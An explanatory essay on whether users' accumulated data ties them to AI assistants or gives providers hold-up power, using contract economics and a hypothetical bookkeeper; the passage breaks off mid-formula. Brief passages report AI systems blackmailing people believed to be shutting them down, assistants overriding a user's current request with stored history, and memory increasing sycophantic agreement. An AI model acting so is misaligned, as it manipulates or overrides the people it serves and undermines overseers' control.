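# User-specific data in AI services: does it tie AI to its users, or give providers power over them?

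## What relationship-specific data is, and the two views of it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. Much of it is relationship-specific data, meaning data about a user that is worth more within that user's relationship with one provider than outside it. Economists have studied such assets since the 1970s, mostly in dealings between firms. They describe two opposing effects of an asset that loses its value when a relationship ends. It gives both parties a reason to continue the relationship, but it also gives one party a chance to demand better terms from the other.

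Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper who works alone, has used the same AI assistant nearly every day for a year. It has her clients' names and habits, the tone she uses with late payers, and the layout she wants for quarterly summaries. It also has a fair amount of information about her health and her divorce, because she asked about those too. The provider then cuts the number of messages her subscription allows, while a rival offers a model that is about as good for about the same price. Ruth would readily choose the rival if she were a new customer, but after a year with her current assistant, she keeps putting off the switch.

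Ruth is invented, but real users describe much the same position. In *When have you switched AI tools, and what made you do it?*, a post on an Adobe customer forum, LaurenClev (2026) writes about leaving ChatGPT for Claude, building up custom skills, memory and projects there, and then running out of capacity and having to work elsewhere. LaurenClev had not been thinking about any of this a year earlier.

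### The economic terms

Ruth's year of explaining herself is a relationship-specific investment, meaning effort or money that loses much of its value if the relationship with a particular partner ends. Her several hundred small corrections are specific to this assistant, but she has also learned to write a clear request, a skill that works with any assistant.

A switching cost is everything a user loses or spends by moving to another provider. Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments like Ruth's, which the customer would have to make again with any new seller. Data is only one source of these costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history, and the personalization built on it, separately from technical configuration and from links to other companies' software. If Ruth stayed only because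 her accounting program connects to no other assistant, her switching cost would not come from what the assistant has stored about her.

A party's outside option is what it gets if the relationship ends. If Ruth leaves, she gets the rival's service with an empty memory, less the trouble of moving. The provider loses her subscription but gets back the computing capacity she used, which offsets the loss a little.

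An asset's quasi-rent is its value in its present relationship minus its value in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is the remaining $3,000. How much of that the publisher can take depends on whether anyone else nearby would use the press. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 for it where it stands, the first can force the price down to just above that figure and gain almost $2,000. With no second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk. Ruth's year of data is like the press, and a rival that could use half her file would protect her much as the second publisher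 protects the owner.

Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. The publisher who claims a bad year and offers $4,000 is holding up the press owner. Klein and colleagues point out that the owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait long for another press, so the owner might allege breakdowns and demand a higher rent. They also distinguish hold-up from monopoly. A quasi-rent can arise even in a market that anyone may enter, because the problem starts only after the asset has become specialised to one partner. Ruth could have picked among several good assistants a year ago, but that does not protect her now.

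This matters mainly because Ruth's agreement with the provider is an incomplete contract, one that leaves some future situations for the parties to settle later. No subscription specifies how good next year's model will be or every use the provider may find for her history. *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel committee's lay account of work by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains the central idea that where a contract cannot specify what to do, it has to specify who decides, and the party with that right gets a better deal later. Economists use the term residual control rights for the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. In practice, the provider holds most of these rights over Ruth's data because it runs the servers and designs the memory.

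A party can use such rights without changing the price, just as Ruth's monthly fee stayed the same. *Going Headless?* (2026) looks at AI firms that serve a single industry and reach their customers through a larger platform. The platform can change what the deal is worth to such a firm by changing its placement or the refund rules, even if the agreed revenue split stays the same.

### Two claims about the same data

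The disagreement over user-specific data comes down to two claims.

The *common stake* view is that data worth most inside the relationship gives the provider and the user a shared interest in making the relationship last, so the provider stays faithful to the user. The *leverage* view is that whoever controls the data can worsen the terms once the other side would lose a lot by leaving.

The common-stake view has respected precedents. Klein and colleagues observe that contracts cannot cover every contingency and that courts are expensive, so trading partners also rely on the threat of taking their future business away. A provider that expects ten years of fees from Ruth risks losing the remaining fees if it cheats her in the second year. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, adds a loss that comes sooner. In Xie's model, outside developers build AI agents on a platform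 that can raise its fees afterwards. Developers who expect this build less, so the platform can complete fewer tasks and its own income falls. The platform may therefore give developers the right to take their work elsewhere because doing so is profitable for it. Ruth's equivalent investment would be the information she gives the assistant and the corrections she makes. A user who expects the provider to take advantage of her later gives less of both, which makes the service worth less to her.

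We should be careful with that analogy, because Xie's developers foresee the hold-up and plan around it, whereas a consumer who began by asking for help with one email probably did not. The common-stake view also has a problem of its own. It relies on Ruth's ability to leave to discipline the provider, but each month of useful data makes the relationship more worth protecting and leaving harder, so her threat to leave becomes less believable.

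In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that language models are similar enough to be largely interchangeable, so companies need another way to keep customers, and personal data is the obvious one. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) similarly warns of a return to "trapping users in online services by their own data". Both describe an incentive, which providers may or may not act on. Even those that do may not gain overall. Klemperer notes that in the simplest models, firms compete so hard for new customers that their early bargains exactly offset the later overcharging, though firms do gain overall in most models and in the limited laboratory evidence.

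The two views predict different things. If the common stake is strong enough, users with the longest histories should get terms at least as good as a newcomer's, and the provider should keep improving the service for them. If the provider's leverage matters more, terms should get worse as leaving becomes harder and improve as it becomes easier. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, offer a prediction of the second kind for others to test. They propose that the wider harms of one-sided memory should be smaller where the law enforces data portability, which is a user's ability to take personal data out of one service and use it in another.

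Loyalty, however, is weak evidence for either view, since Ruth's staying fits both. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a central question about the market is whether people rely on one assistant because it suits them best or because they are stuck. Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing services side by side, doesn't settle the question either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6% of 170 active users kept to a single platform and inferred that switching costs are low. But the sample was probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and someone who uses three assistants may still have nearly all her history in one.

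### User, provider and AI system

To say who is being faithful when a service stays faithful to Ruth, we need to distinguish three parties: Ruth, who is the user; the provider, which is the company that runs the service; and the AI system, which is the model or agent she deals with. Writers often treat the provider and the AI system as one. Dorri and Zwick, for example, describe "the AI (and the organization behind it)" as a single partner with a long memory. That works for describing how it feels to be remembered, but not for deciding what stake each party has.

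Contracts, courts and the prospect of losing revenue can all bind the provider. The provider also has the most obvious leverage, since it sets the limits and prices and decides what the memory is for. Ruth is bound by the effort she has already put in, and hardly at all by her contract if she can cancel at the end of any month. Any leverage she has comes from being a paying customer and from what she has not yet told the provider.

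Ruth's assistant has no assets that a court could seize and no subscription income to lose, so the economic penalties that might restrain its provider don't affect it directly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses making AI agents legally answerable in their own right, and notes that this would require new rules giving them such assets. The common stake can influence the assistant only through the company that trains and instructs it, and that company has imperfect control over it. Hadfield and Koh compare a designer's attempt to specify an AI's goals to an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot write everything down and so cannot be sure what the system is pursuing.

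A provider with every reason to treat Ruth well might therefore still supply an assistant that does not. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes one way this happens: the assistant lets what it has gathered about a user override her current request without her permission. For example, Ruth might decide to go easier on late payers while the assistant keeps drafting stern letters. Nobody has exploited her dependence on the service, and a better contract would not help. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) raises a related doubt about agents with access to a person's email, calendar and purchases. Such an agent has to act on her preferences as well as process her information, and the extra context may let it infer things she never stated.

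An AI system may have leverage of its own. It ordinarily has no power over a user's subscription terms, but it may have access to secrets. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which Claude showed a tendency to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An AI system could apply this kind of pressure without owning the data, as long as it had access to it.

### Pooled data and network effects

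Two other things keep people in a service, and their effects can easily be mistaken for the effect of Ruth's file. One is data pooled across users. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents produce training data as they work, and the firm copies the resulting improvements to all its agents. That makes the service better for everybody, including new users. Within-user learning improves the service for one user from that user's own data, so what the service learns about Ruth this way helps only Ruth. Comparing her with a complete newcomer separates the two effects. If the newcomer would give up as much quality as Ruth by choosing the rival, her personal history is not the cause of the gap. The cause may be pooled data or simply better engineering.

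The other is the network effect, where a product such as the telephone becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. According to the abstract of *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), switching costs give a seller power over the same buyer later on, while network effects give it power over other buyers. Social media had some of each, since leaving a platform meant losing both one's contacts and a feed that had adapted to one's tastes (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*). With chatbots, accumulated context is what keeps users from leaving.

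This partly helps Ruth, because she can leave without persuading anyone to come with her, and a file she could take with her would solve most of her problem. Such a file would do little for someone whose friends all stayed on the old service. The Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, argues that lasting advantage now comes less from network scale alone and more from understanding individuals over time. The report advocates portable memory and does not measure this shift, but if it is right, more and more users will be in Ruth's position.

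### The facts that decide between the views

Much depends on who controls the data. If Ruth kept the file herself and shared it with whichever assistant she was using, she would still have her record of the year if a provider withdrew its model. Formal control may also be weaker than it looks. Bogen reports that when her team tested the memory settings of several assistants, some deletions worked, but in other cases the system only suppressed the fact it had supposedly deleted.

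The provider's hold on Ruth also depends on how long a new assistant would take to learn everything useful about her. If it took only an afternoon, the hold would be weak. Andrew Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, says from experience that a new assistant usually needs "significant input" before it gives him the responses he needs. He also finds that accumulated memory has a downside, so some of what Ruth's assistant has stored over the year may be clutter she would be better off without.

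How much data a user can take to another provider matters for the same reason. Whatever she takes improves her outside option and shrinks the quasi-rent. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) invites people to bring chat archives and AI-written summaries from other assistants into Gemini. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Even with a transcript, a new provider may have to recreate the inferred data, which are the conclusions the old service drew about the user.

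The common-stake view depends on what the provider itself would lose, which is the hardest of these facts to establish. One bookkeeper's subscription matters little to a company with millions of customers, but if the company sets one policy for everyone on Ruth's plan, it risks the fees of all who would leave and of those who hear about the policy and never join. That protects her only as long as the provider cannot treat locked-in customers differently from those who could easily leave. Klemperer finds the pattern of early bargains and later overcharging clearest where sellers can charge new and locked-in customers different prices, and a provider with a year of Ruth's conversations may well be able to work out which kind of customer she is.

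## How an assistant builds up data about one user, and what is lost on leaving

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Ruth's assistant can use the fact that a client pays late only because the provider's software stored it and included it with her new message. The text the model receives before it answers is called its context, and assistant memory is a set of methods for choosing what goes into it. Ruth can download some layers of the stored material but cannot see others.

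### The layers of stored data

The software logs every message and reply, and it makes most of its other data about the user from these transcripts. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that within one conversation, the software adds the earlier messages to each new request, either word for word or shortened. Providers differ in how they give the model access to older conversations. In autumn 2025, according to *The Memory Walled Garden* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), ChatGPT inserted the user's side of roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations into each new chat, while Anthropic gave Claude tools to search old chats when a question called for it.

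Ruth can read her transcripts, and the provider holds them too. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off. Ruth can also export her transcripts. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file that can take up to seven days to arrive, with a download link that expires after 24 hours. Ruth could request this file herself, but a bookkeeper whose employer pays for a Business or Enterprise plan would have to ask whoever runs the workspace.

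Saved facts are short notes about the user, which the software adds to later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Users can ask for a note, but only 4% of these followed an explicit request. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. GPT-4o did the labelling, and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 73% on personal data. The notes were mostly faithful, with 84% based directly on what the user had said.

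Ruth can read, correct and delete these notes, but it is less clear whether she can take them with her. OpenAI describes the export as chat history and "other relevant account data", and does not mention saved memories. But Dash and colleagues recovered such notes from exported conversations, because the log recorded each time the model saved one. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, likewise found 12,112 memories from 766 people in 1,200 donated exports. A rival's software could presumably extract them in the same way.

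The next layer up is a machine-written summary of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT has stored about a person, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once July is over. The company introduced the process in 2025 and rebuilt it in 2026. The summary contains much of the inferred data, and the user sees only part of it. OpenAI shows her an overview that may leave out details the memory can use, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something again does not delete the original source. Some systems go further and compress a user's behaviour into a string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it is then hard for anyone to tell which characteristics the numbers capture.

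Ruth can copy the visible overview or ask the assistant to write her one, which some import tools of 2026 rely on. She can't take the rest, even to another account with the same provider. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that an uploaded archive serves as reference material in a single conversation and doesn't bring over memories or custom instructions.

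Many systems also keep a searchable index of past chats. The software cuts the transcripts into pieces, and a separate embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ruth asks something, the software converts her question the same way and adds the closest pieces to the context. People can't read this index, and it works only with the embedding model that produced it. But losing it hardly matters if the transcripts survive. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) rebuilt such indexes from the stored text for about 1.3 cents each.

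Uploaded files and connected accounts are even easier to replace, because the originals are usually stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, the download can include files used in conversations, and Ruth probably has her spreadsheets anyway. Her email and accounting records stay with the companies that run those services, so a new assistant can reach them if she gives permission and the services support it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* compares the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, to a universal plug. The new assistant does not receive what the old one worked out by combining her calendar with her invoices. If she disconnects an account from the old assistant, past conversations that used its data remain.

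Per-user training would be the hardest layer to move. The developer adjusts the model itself to suit one person, often through a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes the answers without taking up any context. The add-on can't be read as text and fits only the model it was trained with. In 2025 Sampson and Bogen called training on one account merely "conceivable" and found that companies mostly trained models for whole groups or fields of work. There may be little need for per-user training. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tests a system that learns patterns shared by many users and keeps only a tiny code for each one. Given one record of a new user's history, the system classified 80.6% of items correctly, against 79.3% for a rival method with a separate add-on for every user.

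The last layer is what Ruth herself has learned. She knows which mistakes this assistant tends to make, how much detail it needs to get a quarterly summary right, and where the useful settings are. She can take that knowledge with her without anyone's permission, but some of it is useless with another assistant. That loss is probably small for someone who only chats, but it would be larger for a user like LaurenClev, who had built custom skills and projects around one service.

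### Session state that only the provider can read

More data builds up during a single piece of work. Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to trace a discrepancy through six months of invoices. The model reasons at length, looks things up, and condenses the earlier steps when its context fills. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (July 2026), by Earendil, a firm that builds tools for this kind of work, describes how much of this material the user never receives in readable form.

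A model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, is the clearest example of data that is lost on leaving. Providers of closed models charge for this text but don't show it in full. They return it encrypted, and the developer's program sends the encrypted block back with the next request so that the model can continue. Only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic's blocks are tied to the model that produced them, and the company tells developers to remove them when switching models, so they don't carry over even between Anthropic's own models. Providers may also encrypt compacted context, the condensed version of a long session.

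Developers also lack some data for reasons other than encryption. When the provider runs a web search, the developer gets links and citations but not the full passages the model read. If another model were then asked to compare the third source with the first, it would have only the earlier answer and those links and citations. When the provider stores the conversation, the developer's program may hold little more than an identification number. Earendil reports that, by default, OpenAI keeps these stored responses for at least 30 days, while Google keeps them for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier.

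Earendil's engineers call all this "provider-sealed state" and propose testing for it by exporting the session, cancelling the old provider's access, and seeing whether another model can continue. They would also ask whether the user can inspect what the model saw, whether a person can explain afterwards why the system acted as it did, and whether the user can find and delete every copy. The providers do have a privacy argument, since OpenAI can return the sealed reasoning to the customer without keeping a copy. Earendil grants this but objects that the encryption hides the data from the user and not from the provider.

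This account concerns the interfaces that developers use, so sealed state affects Ruth through the applications built on them. Unlike the other layers, it matters most when she is in the middle of a long task, because leaving then could mean starting the task again. The hidden reasoning behind an invoice she settled last March is worth almost nothing now, so sealed state probably adds little to the losses from leaving that have built up over her year.

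### Learning about one user and learning from all users

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) formalizes the difference between learning from one user's data (within-user learning) and learning from pooled data (across-user learning). Google Maps uses across-user learning to predict traffic better as more drivers use it, while a Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household.

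In the model, two firms compete on price for the same customers in every period. A customer values a firm's product at s + f(N), where s is the product's value without any learning and f(N) is the value that learning adds. This added value rises with N until the firm has learned everything it can use. For across-user learning, N is the number of customers the firm has served, while for within-user learning it is the number of times the firm has served this particular customer.

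Suppose that each month of use adds $1 to an assistant's monthly value, up to a limit of $5, and that two assistants cost the same. Ruth's old assistant is worth $10 a month without any learning, and $15 with it. The rival has a better model, worth $12 a month before it has any data about her. If she switches, she is $3 worse off in the first month, $2 in the second and $1 in the third. The two are worth the same to her in the fourth month, and then she gains $1 in the fifth and $2 in every month after that. By the end of the eighth month she has made up her losses. A new user would choose the rival immediately, because neither assistant would have any data about them.

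If the same $5 came from across-user learning instead, the newcomer would also get $15 from the old assistant and $12 from the rival, and would make the same choice as Ruth. Ruth's departure would be too small to change what either firm has learned, so she could try the rival for a month and come back to the same service. She might have good reason to stay, but the data she has given the old assistant would not tie her to it. Only within-user learning gives an individual a switching cost, and that cost grows with use until the firm has nothing more to learn about her.

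The model also shows how the speed of relearning enters. Take an old firm that has learned all it can, at N = M, and a rival that starts from zero and learns along the same curve. The rival wins the customer if its s exceeds the old firm's by at least

(1 − δ) × [(f(M) − f(0)) + δ(f(M) − f(1)) + δ²(f(M) − f(2)) + …]

where δ is the weight the customer puts on next period's value relative to this period's, and the sum stops when the rival has caught up. Each term is the shortfall in one period of catching up, and the factor 1 − δ spreads the total over all the periods to come. With Ruth's figures and a monthly δ of 0.99, the rival has to be better by only about 15 cents a month. A temporary loss is a weak tie for a patient customer. Someone who gives the first bad month far more weight than the later good ones will stay put for much longer.

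Hagiu and Wright find that, all else equal, the winning firm earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. Customers who look ahead know that buying from the leader today weakens the rival's future offer to them, so they want a lower price in return. If customers consider only the current month, this discount disappears.

### When memory improves answers and when it spoils them

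How large f(N) is for a real assistant depends on the question. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, with random codes as the answers so that a model without memory would score roughly zero. They tested two small open models, one Llama and one Qwen. With the whole history in the context, the models answered 71% and 91% of the questions correctly. They scored a little over half with a searchable index, and only 38% and 47% with notes they had written themselves. They did best, at 85% and 99%, when facts were stored in a fixed structure of subject, relation and value, though the researchers had designed that structure around the kinds of fact in the test.

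OpenAI's own tests suggest that memory in a commercial product is improving quickly but still misses a good deal. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for 2025 and 2026. Correct recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy where the passage of time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%. The tests compared one memory system with its successor, on questions chosen because memory should help with them, so they don't measure how much an ordinary user benefits from memory.

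The time-related score concerns one way that memory does harm, which is by treating outdated information as current. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flew home, and later got suggestions for Singapore takeaways again. In OpenAI's own test, a quarter of such cases still went wrong in 2026.

Memory can also bring personal details into answers where nobody wants them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with and without memory, on 1,700 questions designed to catch irrelevant personal detail, excessive agreement and repetition. Every memory system lowered the score, by 26% to 61%. The software fetched memories even for unrelated questions, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The test somewhat favours models without memory, since they can't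 bring up details they don't have, but the memory systems also differed from one another. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that was best at recalling past conversations answered 78% of recall questions acceptably, against 49% for a simple index, but it lowered the *OP-Bench* score by half, while the simple index lowered it by a third.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied excessive agreement using data from real use. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without the students' data, and used another model to judge whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the student raised the rate of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini.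 It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, so developers may be able to train this tendency away. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three popular memory systems, still warns that carrying memories between sessions may increase sycophancy.

Ruth's old assistant therefore has an advantage only on questions where her history matters. If she asks whether she was too harsh with a client, an assistant that has no data about her may well give the better answer.

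### How soon a new assistant catches up

A new assistant can relearn a user's preferences faster than it can rebuild the other data lost on leaving. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that first learns from other people's profiles which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, for instance, so the system can infer several preferences from one answer. It then picks the questions that will reduce its uncertainty most. After five questions, its answers reached 80.8% alignment with the user's preferences, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The users were simulated, and each cared about only two to four things per task, whereas real people's preferences are less tidy. Present assistants are also bad at asking about preferences.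 Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to do so made the answers fit worse than a generic reply.

A system can also perform nearly as well with a little of a user's history as with all of it. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, the system with shared patterns scored 0.560 from one record of a new user's past and 0.621 from the full history, on a measure that counts rare and common categories equally. One record was therefore enough for about 90% of the full-history score, though the system would have earned some of that with no history. *T-POP* (2025) reports quick gains from having a new user choose between pairs of answers. *Agentic-Priors* (October 2026) proposes starting even earlier, by using a language model's general knowledge as the first guess about what a person wants.

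Most of these methods draw on what a provider has learned from other people. Across-user learning at the new provider therefore shortens the within-user learning that Ruth has to repeat, and her switching cost should fall as assistants in general improve. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, describe something similar in speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets removed most of the value of a firm's own customer data. The old assistant also loses its lead when Ruth starts a task that depends on preferences that never came up before. Bose and colleagues note that even an assistant with a long history of a user has to start over in that case.

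Facts about the past are different, because data about other bookkeepers cannot reveal what Ruth agreed with a client in February. A new assistant can learn that only from what she brings with her. Goyal and Ray had their two models use each other's notes. Qwen scored 13 percentage points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 10 points higher with Qwen's, which had kept more of the evidence. Facts in the fixed structure transferred in both directions with almost no change. Rewriting inherited notes never restored the new model to 90% of what it achieved with its own notes. Working from the original history, Qwen reached 90% in 34 of 48 cases, for about 76 cents each. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before finishing.

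*MIGRO* (2026) explains why with a simple example. A user sets a project's budget at 17, then revises it to 18 and later 19. If the memory keeps only the latest figure, no later model, however capable, can recover the first. *MIGRO* therefore keeps every record exactly and allows approximation only in the index used to find them. The records and index both pass to the next model. When a different model took over and kept adding to the same store, its answers kept 99.9% of the quality achieved by rebuilding the whole memory. It is therefore better to save the transcript than a summary written by the old assistant.

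None of these researchers followed real users from one assistant to another, so any timetable for Ruth is an inference. Her preferred tone and layout should take a few days of ordinary corrections, or one short interview if the new assistant asks good questions. If she brings her transcripts and the new provider indexes them properly, most of the facts about her clients could be available within hours of the download arriving. Without them, the new assistant will learn each fact only when the matter next comes up. That would take a month or two for clients she deals with constantly, a quarter for the summaries, and a year for whatever she told the old assistant about the annual accounts.

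## How hold-up works, with a worked example

A new assistant would need months to catch up, so Ruth's old provider has room to raise its terms. In the standard economic account, an investor who expects such a hold-up invests less in the first place.

### From dependence to underinvestment

Once a party has invested, the money is spent whether or not the deal continues. If the partner then asks for a better price, the investor is better off accepting any offer above what the asset would earn elsewhere. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, credit Oliver Williamson, and Klein and colleagues, with recognizing that hold-up is likely when there is a large surplus to divide after the investment and the contract does not make clear how to divide it.

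In the printing-press example from Klein and colleagues, the owner also has fixed costs of $4,000 a day, so the agreed $5,500 just covers the total. If the publisher forces the price down to $3,500, the owner recovers only half of those fixed costs. The owner is still better off keeping the press in place than moving it, but would never have installed it if they had expected the lower price.

The price cut itself only moves money from the owner to the publisher, but if nobody installs the press, both lose. The risk of hold-up can also cause milder waste. A publisher might pay for standby facilities it would not otherwise want, and investors might choose less specialised equipment to avoid being "locked in". Ruth might keep a second subscription just in case.

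### What the provider can charge

Suppose a rival has an equally good model at the same price, so the old assistant's only advantage is Ruth's data. The rival is worth $20 less to her in the first month, then $15, $10 and $5 less, and from the fifth month the two are equal. Leaving costs her $50 in total. If she looks a year ahead, the old provider can charge her up to about $4.17 a month extra ($50 ÷ 12) before she would do better to leave.

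The same ceiling applies to cuts in service. She would accept a lower message limit if it made the plan worth $4 a month less to her, but not if it made the plan worth $5 a month less.

Now suppose 60% of the benefit moves with her. The monthly shortfalls shrink to $8, $6, $4 and $2, so leaving costs her $20 in total, and the most the provider can add falls to about $1.67 a month. Even this imperfect transfer removes more than half of the provider's leverage, although the rival still starts out worse.

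These figures depend on how far ahead Ruth looks and what she expects of the rival. If she planned for two years, she would leave over any extra charge above $2.08 a month. But she might expect the rival to add the same charge as soon as it had caught up. Leaving would then spare her only four months of extra charges, and the old provider could add up to $50 ÷ 4, or $12.50 a month. A rival therefore protects her much better if it can credibly promise steady terms than if it would later add the charge too.

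### How control of an asset affects investment

Grossman and Hart noticed that the older account explained why separate firms might cheat each other, but not why the cheating should stop if one bought the other, as the account suggested. The former owner would become an employee with just as much self-interest.

Their answer concerns residual control rights, which they treat as the essence of ownership. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then learns that more would sell. The contract does not mention a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to have one. Both parties can gain from printing more, so they will probably agree to it, but the owner of the press gets a larger share of the gain by being able to refuse. In the model, renegotiation always leads to the best use of whatever the parties have already built. Ownership matters because it affects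 each side's share, and the share each side expects affects how much it builds.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. They illustrate it with a yacht, a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. At a cost of 100 to himself, the chef could learn a cuisine that would make the service worth 240 to the customer. Nobody else wants that cuisine, and any other skipper could do the job. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both of the others and gets a third of the 240. That is 80, less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the customer alone and gets half, or 120, so he learns it. He would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself.

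The best owner may be someone who invests nothing. Suppose the skipper could also add 240 by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands. If either the chef or the skipper owned the yacht, the other would not invest. Both invest only if the yacht belongs to the customer, whom neither can do without.

Ruth is the customer here, because an assistant adapted to her is worth little without her. She is also the chef, because she does the teaching. Her provider is more like the skipper, because another company could run a model for her about as well. The provider gets a share of the gains largely because it controls the file.

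Hart and Moore also show that two assets that are useless apart should have one owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, either could block the other, and the customer would have to reach an agreement with both. Control of an AI model's encrypted reasoning is similarly split, so storing it does not improve a developer's outside option.

### How much Ruth teaches the assistant

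In a simple model of hold-up, Ruth spends e hours teaching the assistant about her work, and each hour adds $10 to the value of the service. The teaching gets more tiresome as she goes on. Its total cost to her is e²/2 dollars, so after e hours the next one costs her about e dollars. If she leaves, she keeps a share s of the value. She and the provider split the rest equally when they renegotiate.

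If she left, she would keep 10se. If she stays, there is a further 10e − 10se to divide, and she gets half of it. After subtracting her effort, she has

10se + ½(10e − 10se) − e²/2 = 5(1 + s)e − e²/2

which is highest at e = 5(1 + s).

With s = 0.6, for example, she gets $6 of every $10 whatever happens. She also gets half of the remaining $4, so an hour of teaching brings her $8, and she stops after eight hours. The table shows the results for three values of s, all in dollars except the hours.

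| Share that survives leaving | Hours of teaching | Value created | Cost to Ruth | Ruth's net gain | Provider's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 25 | 37.50 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 80 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When nothing survives, Ruth does half as much teaching as would be best for her and the provider together, and a quarter of the possible surplus is lost. If a share of 0.6 survives, most of that loss is recovered. But the provider is $9 worse off, so it has no reason to offer this unless Ruth can pay for it in advance. She would gain $19.50, which is more than enough to cover the provider's loss.

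In reality, Ruth's provider sets its terms without bargaining, and she can accept them or leave. If it takes everything except the share s that she could carry away, an hour of teaching brings her 10s dollars, and she teaches for 10s hours. The provider's gain is then 100s(1 − s). This is zero when s = 0, because she teaches it nothing, and highest when half of the value can leave with her. A provider with all the bargaining power therefore has more reason to allow some portability than one that has to share the gains. Xie's platform is in a similar position, since it lets developers take their work elsewhere because that brings in more work.

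This assumes that Ruth expects the renegotiation. A user who doesn't will teach for ten hours even if s = 0. The total surplus is then the full $50, but the provider takes half of the $100 in value, and the user's half only covers their $50 worth of effort, so the provider ends up with the whole surplus. Unsuspecting users may share their data freely and still lose a great deal from hold-up, so their willingness to share isn't evidence that hold-up is harmless.

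### When personal knowledge becomes a record

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use the property-rights model to study what happens when knowledge itself can be transferred. One example is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Each manager has learned what their neighbourhood likes, and in the model a store is worth nothing without that knowledge.

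As long as the knowledge is only in the manager's head, it is best for her to own the store. She could then carry on alone if she fell out with headquarters, and any effort she puts into learning local tastes improves that fallback. Giving up the store doesn't weaken headquarters' incentives, because headquarters couldn't have run it without her. This is a formal version of Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that people with local knowledge should make the decisions.

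AI weakens the argument by turning such knowledge into records, which headquarters can own along with the store. It can then coordinate all the stores, and the manager's fallback disappears. Central ownership is sure to produce more surplus if

λ > 1 + 3α

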